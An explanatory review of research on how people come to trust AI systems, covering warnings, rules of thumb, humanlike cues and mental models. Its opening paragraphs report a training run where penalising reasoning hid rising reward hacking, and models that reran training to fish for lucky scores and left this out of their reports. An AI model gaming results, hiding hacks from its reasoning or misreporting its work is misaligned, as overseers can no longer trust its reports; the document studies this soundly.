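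Google published an example in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's safety work on a new model. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for "reward hacking" (finding a way to score well without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

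A supervisor who sees fewer admissions of hacking may conclude that a model has improved even though it hacks more often. Suppose hacks rise from 10% of solutions to 12.6%, a relative increase of 26%, and the supervisor accepts every solution whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking. If the reasoning for honest solutions never mentions it, hacks rise from 1.2% of accepted solutions to 5.0%.

A model's final report can be less informative than its reasoning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models hadn't seen the human method. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

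Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If a score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above the average. Sol's report left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Both reports described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods built on. Owen and Bye conclude that the reports "weren't directly untrue", but that researchers would have to check all of such a model's work.

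Fable 5 revealed more in its reasoning, where it wrote that it was rerunning the training "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. The researchers could use this to see what was wrong with the report. If Fable 5 had been trained as in Google's small run, they might have found less in its reasoning.

### A warning that is sometimes wrong

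The photograph program illustrates how veridicality and perceptibility combine. Suppose it displays the warning "blurred" on a share h of the blurred images and, wrongly, on a share f of the clear ones. The user notices each warning with probability p and then decides alone; otherwise they accept the program's label. Without warnings, they would accept every label and score 84%.

On a blurred image, deciding alone raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 75%. Blurred images make up a fifth of the total, so correct warnings add 0.2 × 0.15 × h = 0.03h if the user notices them all. On a clear image, deciding alone lowers the chance from 90% to 75%, so false warnings subtract 0.8 × 0.15 × f = 0.12f. Since the user notices only a share p of the warnings, the change in accuracy is:

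p × (0.03h − 0.12f)

| Warning | h | f | Accuracy if p = 1 | Accuracy if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 87.0% | 84.9% |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.05 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| Too frequent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 79.5% | 82.7% |

Whether the warnings help or harm depends on whether they are true, and p determines the size of the effect. Making a good warning more noticeable improves accuracy, but doing the same for the warning that appears too often reduces it. A designer who tested only whether people saw the warning could count the second change as a success.

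The warning helps only if h is more than four times f, which means that more than half of the warnings must be correct. Clear images are four times as common as blurred ones, so even if only a small share of clear images trigger the warning, there will be many false warnings. A developer might truthfully advertise that the too-frequent warning catches 90% of blurred images, but 57% of the warnings it gives are false.

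Truth and noticing can be separated neatly only if the user is equally likely to notice correct and false warnings. If the user studied blurred images more closely, they might notice every correct warning but only half of the false ones. The too-frequent warning would then raise accuracy by 0.027 − 0.018 = 0.009, to 84.9%, instead of lowering it.

The result also depends on how accurate the user is. If users were right on only 60% of images when working alone, a perfect warning that they always noticed would leave the score at 84%, because they would do no better than the program on blurred images. People in the Steyvers experiments were in a similar position when they recognised a doubtful answer but didn't know the right one.

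## How people interpret cues: reasoning, analogy, feeling and prior belief

Two people who notice the same accurate warning may draw different conclusions from it. Lee and See describe three routes from information about a machine to trust in it. On the analytic route, a person works out what the machine is likely to do and what they stand to gain or lose. On the analogical route, they judge the machine by its category, a rule or its reputation. On the affective route, they go by a feeling, such as unease when something unexpected happens.

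### One error, three readings

Suppose the photograph program labels a blurred dog "cat". A user who reasons analytically asks why. If they suspect the blur, they can check whether they label other blurred pictures better than the program does and, if so, reject its labels only for those. Lee and See consider this kind of reasoning a useful standard for how much people should trust a machine, but doubt that it describes how trust usually develops, because even experts seldom compare all the alternatives.

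A second user judges by analogy. They may reject every animal label because they have heard that image programs are bad at animals, or put the error down to bad luck because a colleague praised the program. Lee and See cite a 1995 study by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller of how people respond to warnings. False alarms tend to slow people's responses, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

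Judging by category saves effort and is often sensible. We trust an engineer we have never met because engineers are trained and regulated. But Lee and See warn that such trust is fragile because it depends on conditions staying normal. Someone who accepts the labels from a program that labels pictures because a reputable company made it has no reason to treat a blurred picture differently.

A third user feels alarmed by the error. They may look harder at the next few labels, or stop using the program without being able to explain why. Lee and See think feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse, so this user may also start finding reasons to reject good labels.

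Only the analytic user needs a detailed mental model, while the others can decide with hardly any idea of how the program works. This fits poorly with a theory in which people interpret cues, build a mental model and then choose. In practice, people mix these routes. For example, alarm may prompt someone to look for the blur.

### Rules of thumb

Liao and Sundar's *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* deals mainly with the analogical route, though in different terms. In their model, MATCH, users learn about an AI's actual qualities from cues in its output, in the information about how it works and in the way they interact with it. They can process these cues systematically, by examining the evidence, or heuristically, by applying a rule of thumb. They tend to use rules of thumb when they lack the ability or motivation to examine the evidence. MATCH has no separate route for feeling,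 although Liao and Sundar mention feeling when they review Lee and See's work.

Several of these rules could apply to the photograph program. A user who follows the "authority heuristic" trusts it because a regulator has certified it. One who follows the "machine heuristic" believes that machines are more reliable than people. One who follows the "explainability heuristic" assumes that a program able to explain itself must be good at its job. This last rule could be why people sometimes over-rely on a program that gives explanations, since they may respond to the presence of an explanation without thinking about its content.

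The value of a rule can depend on who uses it. Liao and Sundar cite a study in which people took an AI's agreement with their own judgement as a sign of its ability. Suppose there are only two possible labels, the program is right with probability a, and the user is right with probability u. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = au + (1 − a)(1 − u)

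| User's own accuracy | Agreement with a program that is 60% accurate | Agreement with a program that is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59% | 86% |
| 75% | 55% | 70% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% |

An expert can learn a lot about a program from how often it agrees with them, while someone who guesses learns nothing. Liao and Sundar therefore think the rule could be acceptable for experts but unfounded for novices. Agreement can still mislead experts, because their errors and the program's are often not independent. If an image is blurred, for example, both may choose the same wrong label.

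Nobody can examine everything, so Liao and Sundar suggest that designers make people's rules of thumb more reliable rather than try to eliminate them. For example, people tend to hold on to their first impression of a system, so a designer can show them its accuracy when they start using it. Liao and Sundar also recommend cues that are hard to produce, such as certification by an established review board. A developer with a bad program can easily copy an attractive layout but would have more trouble getting certified.

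The best-known evidence on surface cues comes from websites. In 2001, Fogg and colleagues had over 1,400 people in the United States and Europe evaluate 51 elements of websites. The elements fell into seven factors, five of which increased credibility. The strongest was "real-world feel", followed by ease of use, expertise, trustworthiness and tailoring to the user. The other two, commercial implications and amateurism, reduced it. According to Lee and See, real-world feel includes a quick response, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. A quick response is hardly evidence that what a company publishes is true, though an address is some evidence that the company exists.

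The survey recorded what people thought influenced them, and they may have been wrong. The title of the University of Washington's summary reflects this limitation: *What Do People Think Makes Them Think a Web Site Provides Credible Information?* In another survey by Fogg, which Liao and Sundar cite, 2,500 people mentioned the look of the design more often than any other cue.

### What people believe beforehand

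People have expectations of a machine before they see it do anything. Alarcon and Capiola discuss two sets of general beliefs that underlie these expectations. The propensity to trust machines is a general tendency to use them or view them favourably. The "perfect automation schema" combines high expectations of machines with all-or-none thinking, the belief that one should abandon a machine if it makes an error. Alarcon and Capiola regard both as beliefs that people learn from experience, not as personality traits.

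All-or-none thinking can lead people to abandon a program that is more accurate than they are. The photograph program is right 84% of the time, so the chance of at least one error in ten labels is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or 83%. A user who gives up on the program at the first error they notice will probably soon be labelling alone, with 75% accuracy. Even a program that is right 99% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one error in its first hundred labels.

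To model Alarcon and Capiola's proposition that these beliefs fade with experience, we can treat a user's initial expectation as if it were worth k observed labels. After n real labels, the new expectation is:

(k × initial expectation + n × observed accuracy) / (k + n)

Suppose that k is 25 and that two users initially expect accuracies of 95% and 55%. After 25 labels, of which 21 are right, they expect 89.5% and 69.5%. After 225 labels, with the same share right, they expect 85.1% and 81.1%, so the gap between them has shrunk from 40 points to 4. The more sceptical user needs 56 labels before expecting the program to do better than their own accuracy of 75%.

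The model assumes that users learn which labels were right and weigh each label equally, whatever they already believe. Alarcon and Capiola's next proposition, that general beliefs also affect how people process new information, contradicts the second assumption. A user who treats one error as decisive won't average it with 21 successes. Initial beliefs may therefore fade quickly in people who weigh the evidence evenly and persist in people who don't. Alarcon and Capiola base the idea of fading largely on research into trust between people, so it needs testing with machines.

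Lee and See cite research in which people with a high propensity to trust were better at predicting whether others were trustworthy, so a trusting disposition doesn't necessarily make people gullible. They also describe a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say this needs further study.

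What people know about a task also affects how much they trust an algorithm to do it. Alarcon and Capiola describe experiments by Jessup and colleagues (2024) in which people were reluctant to use an algorithm to predict students' grades but over-trusted one that classified software projects. The participants may not have known enough about software to judge the second algorithm. Most people have some idea of what makes a good student, and may rate that idea too highly.

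### What training in AI changes

The research Alarcon and Capiola cite found faith in numbers among both novices and people with AI training, although they attribute it to novices. *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, first appeared in 2021) compared 96 students on an AI course with 53 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers.

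The three robots made identical moves and differed only in the messages they displayed. One gave reasons in everyday language. Another announced each move, for example "I will move right". The third displayed the values its algorithm had assigned to the possible moves, as unlabelled numbers. All three chose the move with the highest value. Participants ranked the robots on five measures, including intelligence, understandability and participants' confidence in them.

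The robot that gave reasons did best overall, and its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its moves. The students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, but ranked the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. The online workers preferred announcements to numbers on every measure except intelligence, on which they showed no preference among the three robots.

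The written answers help explain this. Many students took numbers as a sign of an algorithm and thought they could use them to diagnose faults, although only a few worked out what the numbers represented. Some online workers were impressed because the numbers made no sense to them, and one "deemed it to be intelligent" for that reason.

Ehsan and colleagues call this faith unwarranted, and since the robots behaved identically, none deserved to rank as more intelligent. But the students were right that the numbers were related to the algorithm. The robot did act on them, though they didn't show why one move was worth more than another. The reasons people ranked highest had the weakest connection to the robot's decisions, because they came from a separate program that produced plausible accounts of what a person might have been thinking while making the same moves.

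The differences between the groups may not all be due to AI training, because one group were university students and the other were paid online workers. Participants also had to rank the robots without ties, even if they saw no difference between them. The study recorded only opinions, so it can't show whether anyone would have relied more on the robot with the numbers. Still, it suggests that training can give people a new reason to use the same rule of thumb, instead of replacing the rule with careful analysis.

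### Humanlike cues

When a cue reminds people of a human being, they can interpret a machine by applying what they know about people. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, distinguish four kinds of humanlike cue in systems based on language models. A cartoon face is a perceptual cue, writing "I'm sorry" is a linguistic one, adapting to a user's habits is a behavioural one, and appearing to reconsider an answer is a cognitive one. Designers put these cues into a system, and users respond by attributing thoughts, feelings or intentions to it.

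Xiao and colleagues advise designers to match the strength of these cues to the system's ability. If a system looks more human than its abilities justify, people may feel uncomfortable and reject it. Adding human cues doesn't always increase trust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people trusted a system that spoke entirely in a synthetic voice more than one that mixed synthetic and human speech.

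Humanlike cues can still be useful if, like a well-placed "I am not sure", they match the system's real confidence.

People differ in how readily they see human qualities in a machine, and the same person may vary from one occasion to another. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, explain this with three factors. The first is how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to apply. The other two are motives, the desire to understand and predict what is around us and the desire for company. On this theory, a lonely user is especially likely to treat a program as human if it talks in the first person and often behaves unexpectedly.

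Five studies by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, reported in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, support the role of the motive to understand. When the researchers strengthened this motive by making nonhuman agents seem less predictable, people attributed more human qualities to them. This suggests that people may turn to human explanations when they lack a good mental model of a machine. If the photograph program keeps failing for no apparent reason, a user may decide that it is stubborn, while a user who knows about the blur has less need for that explanation.

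Descriptions of a machine can have a similar effect to its features. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in November 2024 with 470 American adults who had no specialist knowledge of AI. Participants watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

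| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the overall rating by about a third of a point. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers weren't only repeating what they had heard. Viewers of the companion video trusted language models' output less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 compared with 4.77 out of 7), so people can evidently attribute more of a mind to a system without trusting it more.

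In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and 10 of the capacities, and the companion video had a similar effect. These participants also answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictitious language model whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers contained contradictions. Which video people watched made no clear difference to their overall reliance on Theta. They agreed with it 77% of the time after the companion video and 76% of the time after no video.

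The machine video did make a difference when Theta's answers contained contradictions. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. Among those who had watched the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. The video seems to have made them more alert to contradictions without making them reject answers in general.

Using Theta also seems to have weakened the effect of the companion video. Viewers who had already answered the questions rated the model's cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't. This fits the idea that general beliefs fade as people gain experience, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.042), and ratings of emotional capacities did not drop similarly. The tasks were also short and the stakes low, so people who use a language model for companionship every day might react differently.

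### The objection from feeling

If trust is ultimately a feeling, as Lee and See believe, it may seem wrong to describe the decision to rely on a machine as information processing. A user could stop using a program because it made them uneasy, even if every figure on its display was accurate and easy to read.

Lee and See's strongest evidence comes from research by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues. Some patients with damage to part of the brain's prefrontal cortex can still reason well, but their emotions and decision-making are badly impaired. In a gambling task, these patients went for immediate rewards and did much worse than other people in the long run. Healthy people showed a change in skin conductance, a physical sign of emotion, after a large loss, but the patients did not. With experience, healthy people also began to show this response before risky choices, and they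 started to avoid such choices before they recognised them as risky.

The same result helps answer the objection. Healthy people could react before a risky choice only because earlier losses had affected them, so the feeling carried information about past results. Lee and See similarly say that feelings can alert people when a machine doesn't behave as they expected, and direct their attention when it is too complex for them to model fully. A user who grows uneasy at blurred photographs without knowing why has learnt something true about the program.

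Alarcon and Capiola also include feeling in their account. They classify attitudes by how pleasant they are and how much mental effort they involve. Curiosity and suspicion both take a lot of effort, but only curiosity is pleasant. An unexpected label might make a user curious if little is at stake and suspicious if the risk is high. They cite research suggesting that people take a broader view of information when they feel good and a narrower one when they feel bad. Their diagram puts attitudes after perceptions, but this research implies that feelings also affect what people perceive.

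The reply works only for feelings that depend on how the machine behaves. Lee and See report that cool colours and a balanced layout can induce trust, but a pleasant feeling produced by a colour scheme contains no information about the machine's accuracy. If the theory counts every feeling as information processing, no result could contradict it. A more useful question is how closely people's feelings follow a machine's errors, which probably varies from one display to another.

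An experimenter could measure skin conductance while people check the photograph program's labels, and see whether it rises on blurred pictures before they can explain that blur is the problem. Some participants could also hear sad music unrelated to the program. If the music changed their reliance as much as the errors did, the objection would be serious. The gambling experiments can't settle this, because participants didn't have to decide whether to trust a machine. Feelings about machines may also differ from feelings about people. In a brain-imaging study by Rilling and colleagues that Lee and See describe, two brain regions became active when people cooperated successfully with another person, but only one did when the partner was a computer.

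## What mental models contain and how they are measured

People can know a lot about a machine without knowing when to rely on it. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes functional mental models, which tell people how to use a system, from structural ones, which tell them in detail how and why it works. A novice may know only that a computer displays what they type and stores it after they press "save". This very simple model still lets them predict correctly that they will lose their work if they switch off the computer without saving.

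*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) focuses on a third kind of knowledge, knowing when the system errs. It uses the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. A user of the photograph program may know which button accepts a label (functional knowledge) and that the program compares pictures with patterns it learnt from examples (structural knowledge). But to decide which labels to reject, they need to know that the program does badly on blurred pictures.

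Structural knowledge can help people work out the error boundary. Someone who knows that a program looks for sharp outlines might guess that blur would cause trouble. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) points out that with machine learning, this is often too hard even for the developers, who have to test a system to find out what it has learnt. The paper proposes that developers share their findings with users as "behavior descriptions" of how well the system performs on particular groups of cases.

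### Simple and consistent errors

Bansal and colleagues tested what makes an error boundary easy to learn. They hired people online to check objects on a simulated production line for defects, with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that supplied the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, while pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned more on average than pressing the button only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

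The researchers decided at random what counted as a defect, so workers couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learnt to avoid small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and needed about 45 objects to realise that colour made no difference.

Workers earned more when a single rule covered Marvin's errors, such as "red and square", than when it took two, such as "red and square" and "small and circular". They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider.

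The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin failed on 70%, 85% or all of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on the others, workers gradually learnt when to accept its answers. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of the others, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed near 50%. The rule was harder to see in this case, and even a worker who knew it could expect only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent from each answer they accepted, compared with 4 cents when every error fitted the rule. Some workers may have pressed the button because accepting earned them little, rather than because they had a poor mental model.

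Under the same payoffs, a less accurate machine can be more useful. Suppose one version of Marvin gets 20 objects in 100 wrong, all of them small circles, while another gets only 10 wrong, but at random. A worker who knows this accepts the first version's other 80 answers and earns $3.20. With the second version, the worker's best option is to accept everything, which earns 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents, or $2.

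*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may work better in a team than a more capable one. It describes a study in which researchers planted failures in the AI in a combat game. One version stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could switch the AI off at the right time, or use their own units to draw enemies out of that corner so that the AI didn't fail.

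Bansal's workers never learnt how Marvin worked, so the experiment can't show that knowing a machine's errors is more useful than knowing its workings. That conclusion rests more on logic, since whether to accept an answer depends on how likely it is to be right, and knowing the workings helps only if it improves that estimate. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably made the learning look easier than it was. The workers could see the features in the rule, but when users can't see the cause, as with the photograph program that failed on unfamiliar cameras, even consistent errors look random. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of error.

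### Generalising from a few cues

People often have to judge a machine from little evidence. In 2005, Sara Kiesler and colleagues found that people estimated what a robot knows by extrapolating from their own knowledge and from the robot's origin and language. They expected a robot from Hong Kong to know more about landmarks there than a robot from New York would. Where a robot was built is weak evidence of what is in its memory, though the same inference would be sensible about a person who had grown up in Hong Kong.

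Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of its performance on another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

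Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change, but the changes that did occur were fairly predictable. A small language model trained on the judgements distinguished pairs that changed people's minds from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.81. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Question difficulty also seems to matter. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour was likely to change people's estimate for a complex chemistry question, while a right answer was not.

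This kind of reasoning works quite well for people because someone who can do hard calculus can usually do easy calculus. Language models are less consistent. Llama-2 70B, for example, kept track of the players' positions in one puzzle about a football match but failed on another with very similar wording.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits asks it only about arithmetic and gets only right answers. A user who assumes that the second can do any mathematics may ask it all three kinds of question equally often, and a third of its answers are wrong. From one question of each kind, the second user gets two right answers and a wrong one, while the first user asks only the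 arithmetic question and gets one right answer. The two models are equally useful if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and the weaker model is better if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models, using estimates of what people would believe after seeing one answer. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For users who demand 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, but the best model scored only 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people believe the model's wrong answers. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and the best model's about 61%. This difference could be due to chance, because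 the estimates are based on only 500 pairs of questions. The calculus example shows that a stronger model can mislead people more, but these results are weak evidence that this happened with the real models.

People also draw conclusions from what an interface displays. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines on a page with an AI assistant's panel. The assistant only summarised the post for some participants, while for others it also tagged the topics and checked the facts. About half of the participants also saw a brief reason for the assistant's output.

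People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more (a standardised effect of 0.40). The effect on how intelligent it seemed was only 0.13 and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Giving a reason had no detectable effect on how intelligent the assistant seemed, although three-quarters of the people who saw one reported afterwards that the assistant had explained itself.

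People who considered the assistant more versatile also tended to consider it more intelligent, with a standardised coefficient of 0.60. This association alone doesn't show that adding functions makes an assistant seem more intelligent. If the relationship were entirely causal, showing three functions should have raised perceived intelligence by about 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The observed increase was 0.13, with a margin of error of about 0.12 in either direction, so the experiment can't quite rule out an entirely causal relationship.

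The panel's heading stated how many functions it contained, so the clearest result may show little more than that people read the heading. Participants also couldn't try the assistant on their own tasks, and the researchers didn't ask what else people expected it to do. Asking whether it could translate the post, for example, would have shown whether people generalised from the functions they saw to others.

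### Sound and complete explanations

Explanations might improve on these guesses. Kulesza and colleagues describe explanations by their soundness (how true each part is of the system) and their completeness (how much of the system they cover). Substituting a simpler model for the real one makes an explanation less sound, and leaving out some of the reasoning makes it less complete. Soundness is veridicality applied to explanations, but neither veridicality nor perceptibility covers completeness. Alarcon and Capiola ask only for the "appropriate amount" of information.

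To test the two qualities, Kulesza's group built a music recommender. It found listeners with tastes similar to a participant's and used 100 decision trees to choose songs by artists those listeners liked. Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommendations, with explanations on paper that came in four versions. After each song, they said why they thought the system had chosen it.

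| Soundness | Completeness | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the real decision trees, 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty and an overview of how it worked |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that approximated the real ones, 10 similar listeners and the system's certainty |
| High | Low | A sample of the real trees and 5 similar listeners |
| Low | High | A tree with only one feature, 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty and the overview |

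Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones. People who saw the fullest explanations got three of the four highest scores, and most of those who saw the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the medium one to work best. Only people with the fullest version correctly described how the system selected songs. The researchers conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, though very unsound explanations were more mentally demanding and lost people's trust.

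With only about four people per version, one or two unusually attentive participants could have produced this pattern. The scoring may also have favoured the fullest version, since it gave people more true things to repeat. A person who makes six correct statements and one mistake scores higher than one who makes three correct statements and no mistakes. The scores also don't measure whether a person can predict which songs the system will get wrong.

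How much people need to understand about how a system works depends on what they want to do with it. In *Tell me more?*, an earlier study by Kulesza's group, people who developed better mental models of a recommender also controlled it better, although a human instructor had explained the system. People who want to change a recommender's choices need to know what those choices depend on, but knowing when it tends to choose badly is enough if they only want to decide whether to play the next song.

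### A word game and a writing assistant

In 2020, Katy Gero and colleagues studied how people understand an AI that plays a cooperative word-guessing game. They first asked players to think aloud and then had a larger group play online and answer questions about the AI. Players who won more often estimated the AI's abilities more accurately. Their better estimates may have helped them win, or they may have learned more about its abilities by winning.

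*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) lists the three parts of a mental model that Gero's group identified: the AI's behaviour on a large scale, its knowledge of various topics and its behaviour in individual outputs. None of these describes the underlying technology, and Gero's group argued that understanding the technology isn't enough.

Rismani and colleagues tested whether such an account helps people oversee a writing assistant. They asked 48 people who knew little about these tools to write a cover letter for a customer service job in up to 20 minutes. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions. Two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake.

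People who watched the longer video correctly answered more questions about how the assistant worked, but their letters contained more errors per word (a difference of 0.67 standard deviations). They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The researchers rated the two groups' letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the errors may have occurred because the explanation made the assistant seem more competent and led people to trust it too much.

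This result needs to be replicated. Two-thirds of the people who watched the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who watched the long one, although the researchers found no sign that this explained why people accepted faulty suggestions. In a pilot with eight people, the result had gone the other way, with faulty suggestions making up 22% of the suggestions accepted after the short video and 11% after the long one.

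The longer video may also have left out what people most needed to know to oversee the assistant. It explained that a language model wrote the suggestions and that the system filtered them, but not that a further step inserted mistakes. Some viewers may have assumed that the filter removed bad suggestions. However, people didn't need to predict these mistakes, because they could see them in the text, and all the participants noticed that some suggestions were faulty. The experiment may therefore have measured how carefully people read more than how well they knew the assistant's error boundary.

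### Ways of measuring a mental model

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people say and do. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) reviews eleven methods of doing this and presents a rating scale for explanations. The table applies three of the methods, and a simple rating, to the photograph program.

| Method | What the user does | Main strength | Main weakness |
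|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Comments on each label while deciding whether to accept it | Gives rich detail | Takes researchers a long time to transcribe and analyse |
| Diagram | Draws how the program gets from a picture to a label | Shows how the user connects ideas | Takes the user time to draw |
| Prediction | Says what the program will do with new pictures | Gives a quick view of the model | Depends on which pictures the researcher chooses |
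| Rating scale | Rates statements such as "I understand how the program works" | Is quick and easy to score | Records only how well people feel they understand |

Predicting a system's behavior seems closest to what a mental model is for, but what a prediction task measures depends on the question. Researchers can ask people which label the program will give or whether the label will be right, and only the second question tests knowledge of the error boundary. In the experiments with New York apartments, for example, people who saw a simple model's weights were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large errors.

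Even the second question may not be enough if people can answer only yes or no. The photograph program is right on 60% of blurred pictures, so a user who knows this should still predict a correct label for each one. A user who has never thought about blur would give the same answers. Asking for a percentage distinguishes these users, because the one who knows about blur would say 90% for clear pictures and 60% for blurred ones, while the other might say 84% for both. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it.

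Different methods of measuring mental models can give different results. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions. They also cite 1984 research by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. If a researcher had only asked those people to describe the process, they might have seemed ignorant.

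For this reason, Hoffman and colleagues advise researchers to use more than one method, though perhaps with only 10 or 12 of the participants. If people with better mental models also perform better, later studies could measure performance instead. But researchers need to check this for each task, because a user who accepts every label from the photograph program scores 84% without knowing anything about it. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), it is also still unclear how researchers should quantify the mental models that people and AI agents are supposed to share when they work as a team.

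### Feeling that one understands

Alarcon and Capiola equate understanding with a person's perceptions of performance, process and purpose, and they note that researchers typically assess mental models by measuring these perceptions. If understanding is the same as these perceptions, a questionnaire should be enough to measure it.

People overestimate how well they understand complex systems. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips. People gave lower ratings after trying to explain how the devices worked. Hoffman and colleagues therefore suggest asking people for an explanation, which can both reveal and correct the overestimate.

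The evidence about AI is less direct. Kulesza and colleagues mention a study by Cramer's group in which explanations helped people believe they understood a recommender, but the researchers never measured their actual understanding. In the squirrel experiment, people who found the program's process clearer did not correct more of its errors than other participants did.

Hoffman's rating scale is designed to measure the feeling of understanding. Respondents judge, for example, whether an explanation seems complete and has enough detail. In a trial, eight volunteers gave good explanations an average of 42.75 points and bad ones 30, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and false statements, so they were fairly easy to recognise. The trial didn't test whether people would give a low rating to a detailed,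 fluent explanation that was false.

Alarcon and Capiola call understanding highly subjective and allow that a person may misunderstand a system. On this view, a rating records what someone believes, even if the belief is wrong. However, two users who both rate the photograph program's performance 4 out of 5 may expect very different results on blurred pictures. Researchers could instead ask users how often the program is right on those pictures. The answers would still be perceptions, but researchers could compare them with the true figure of 60%.

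## From mental model to the decision to rely

A user who knows that the photograph program is right on 60% of blurred pictures still has to decide whether to accept its label for the next one. The simplest rule is to accept a label if the program is more likely to be right than the user. The user is right 75% of the time, so under this rule they should accept labels on clear pictures and reject them on blurred ones. But the rule leaves out how serious a mistake would be and how much work it takes to label a picture without the program.

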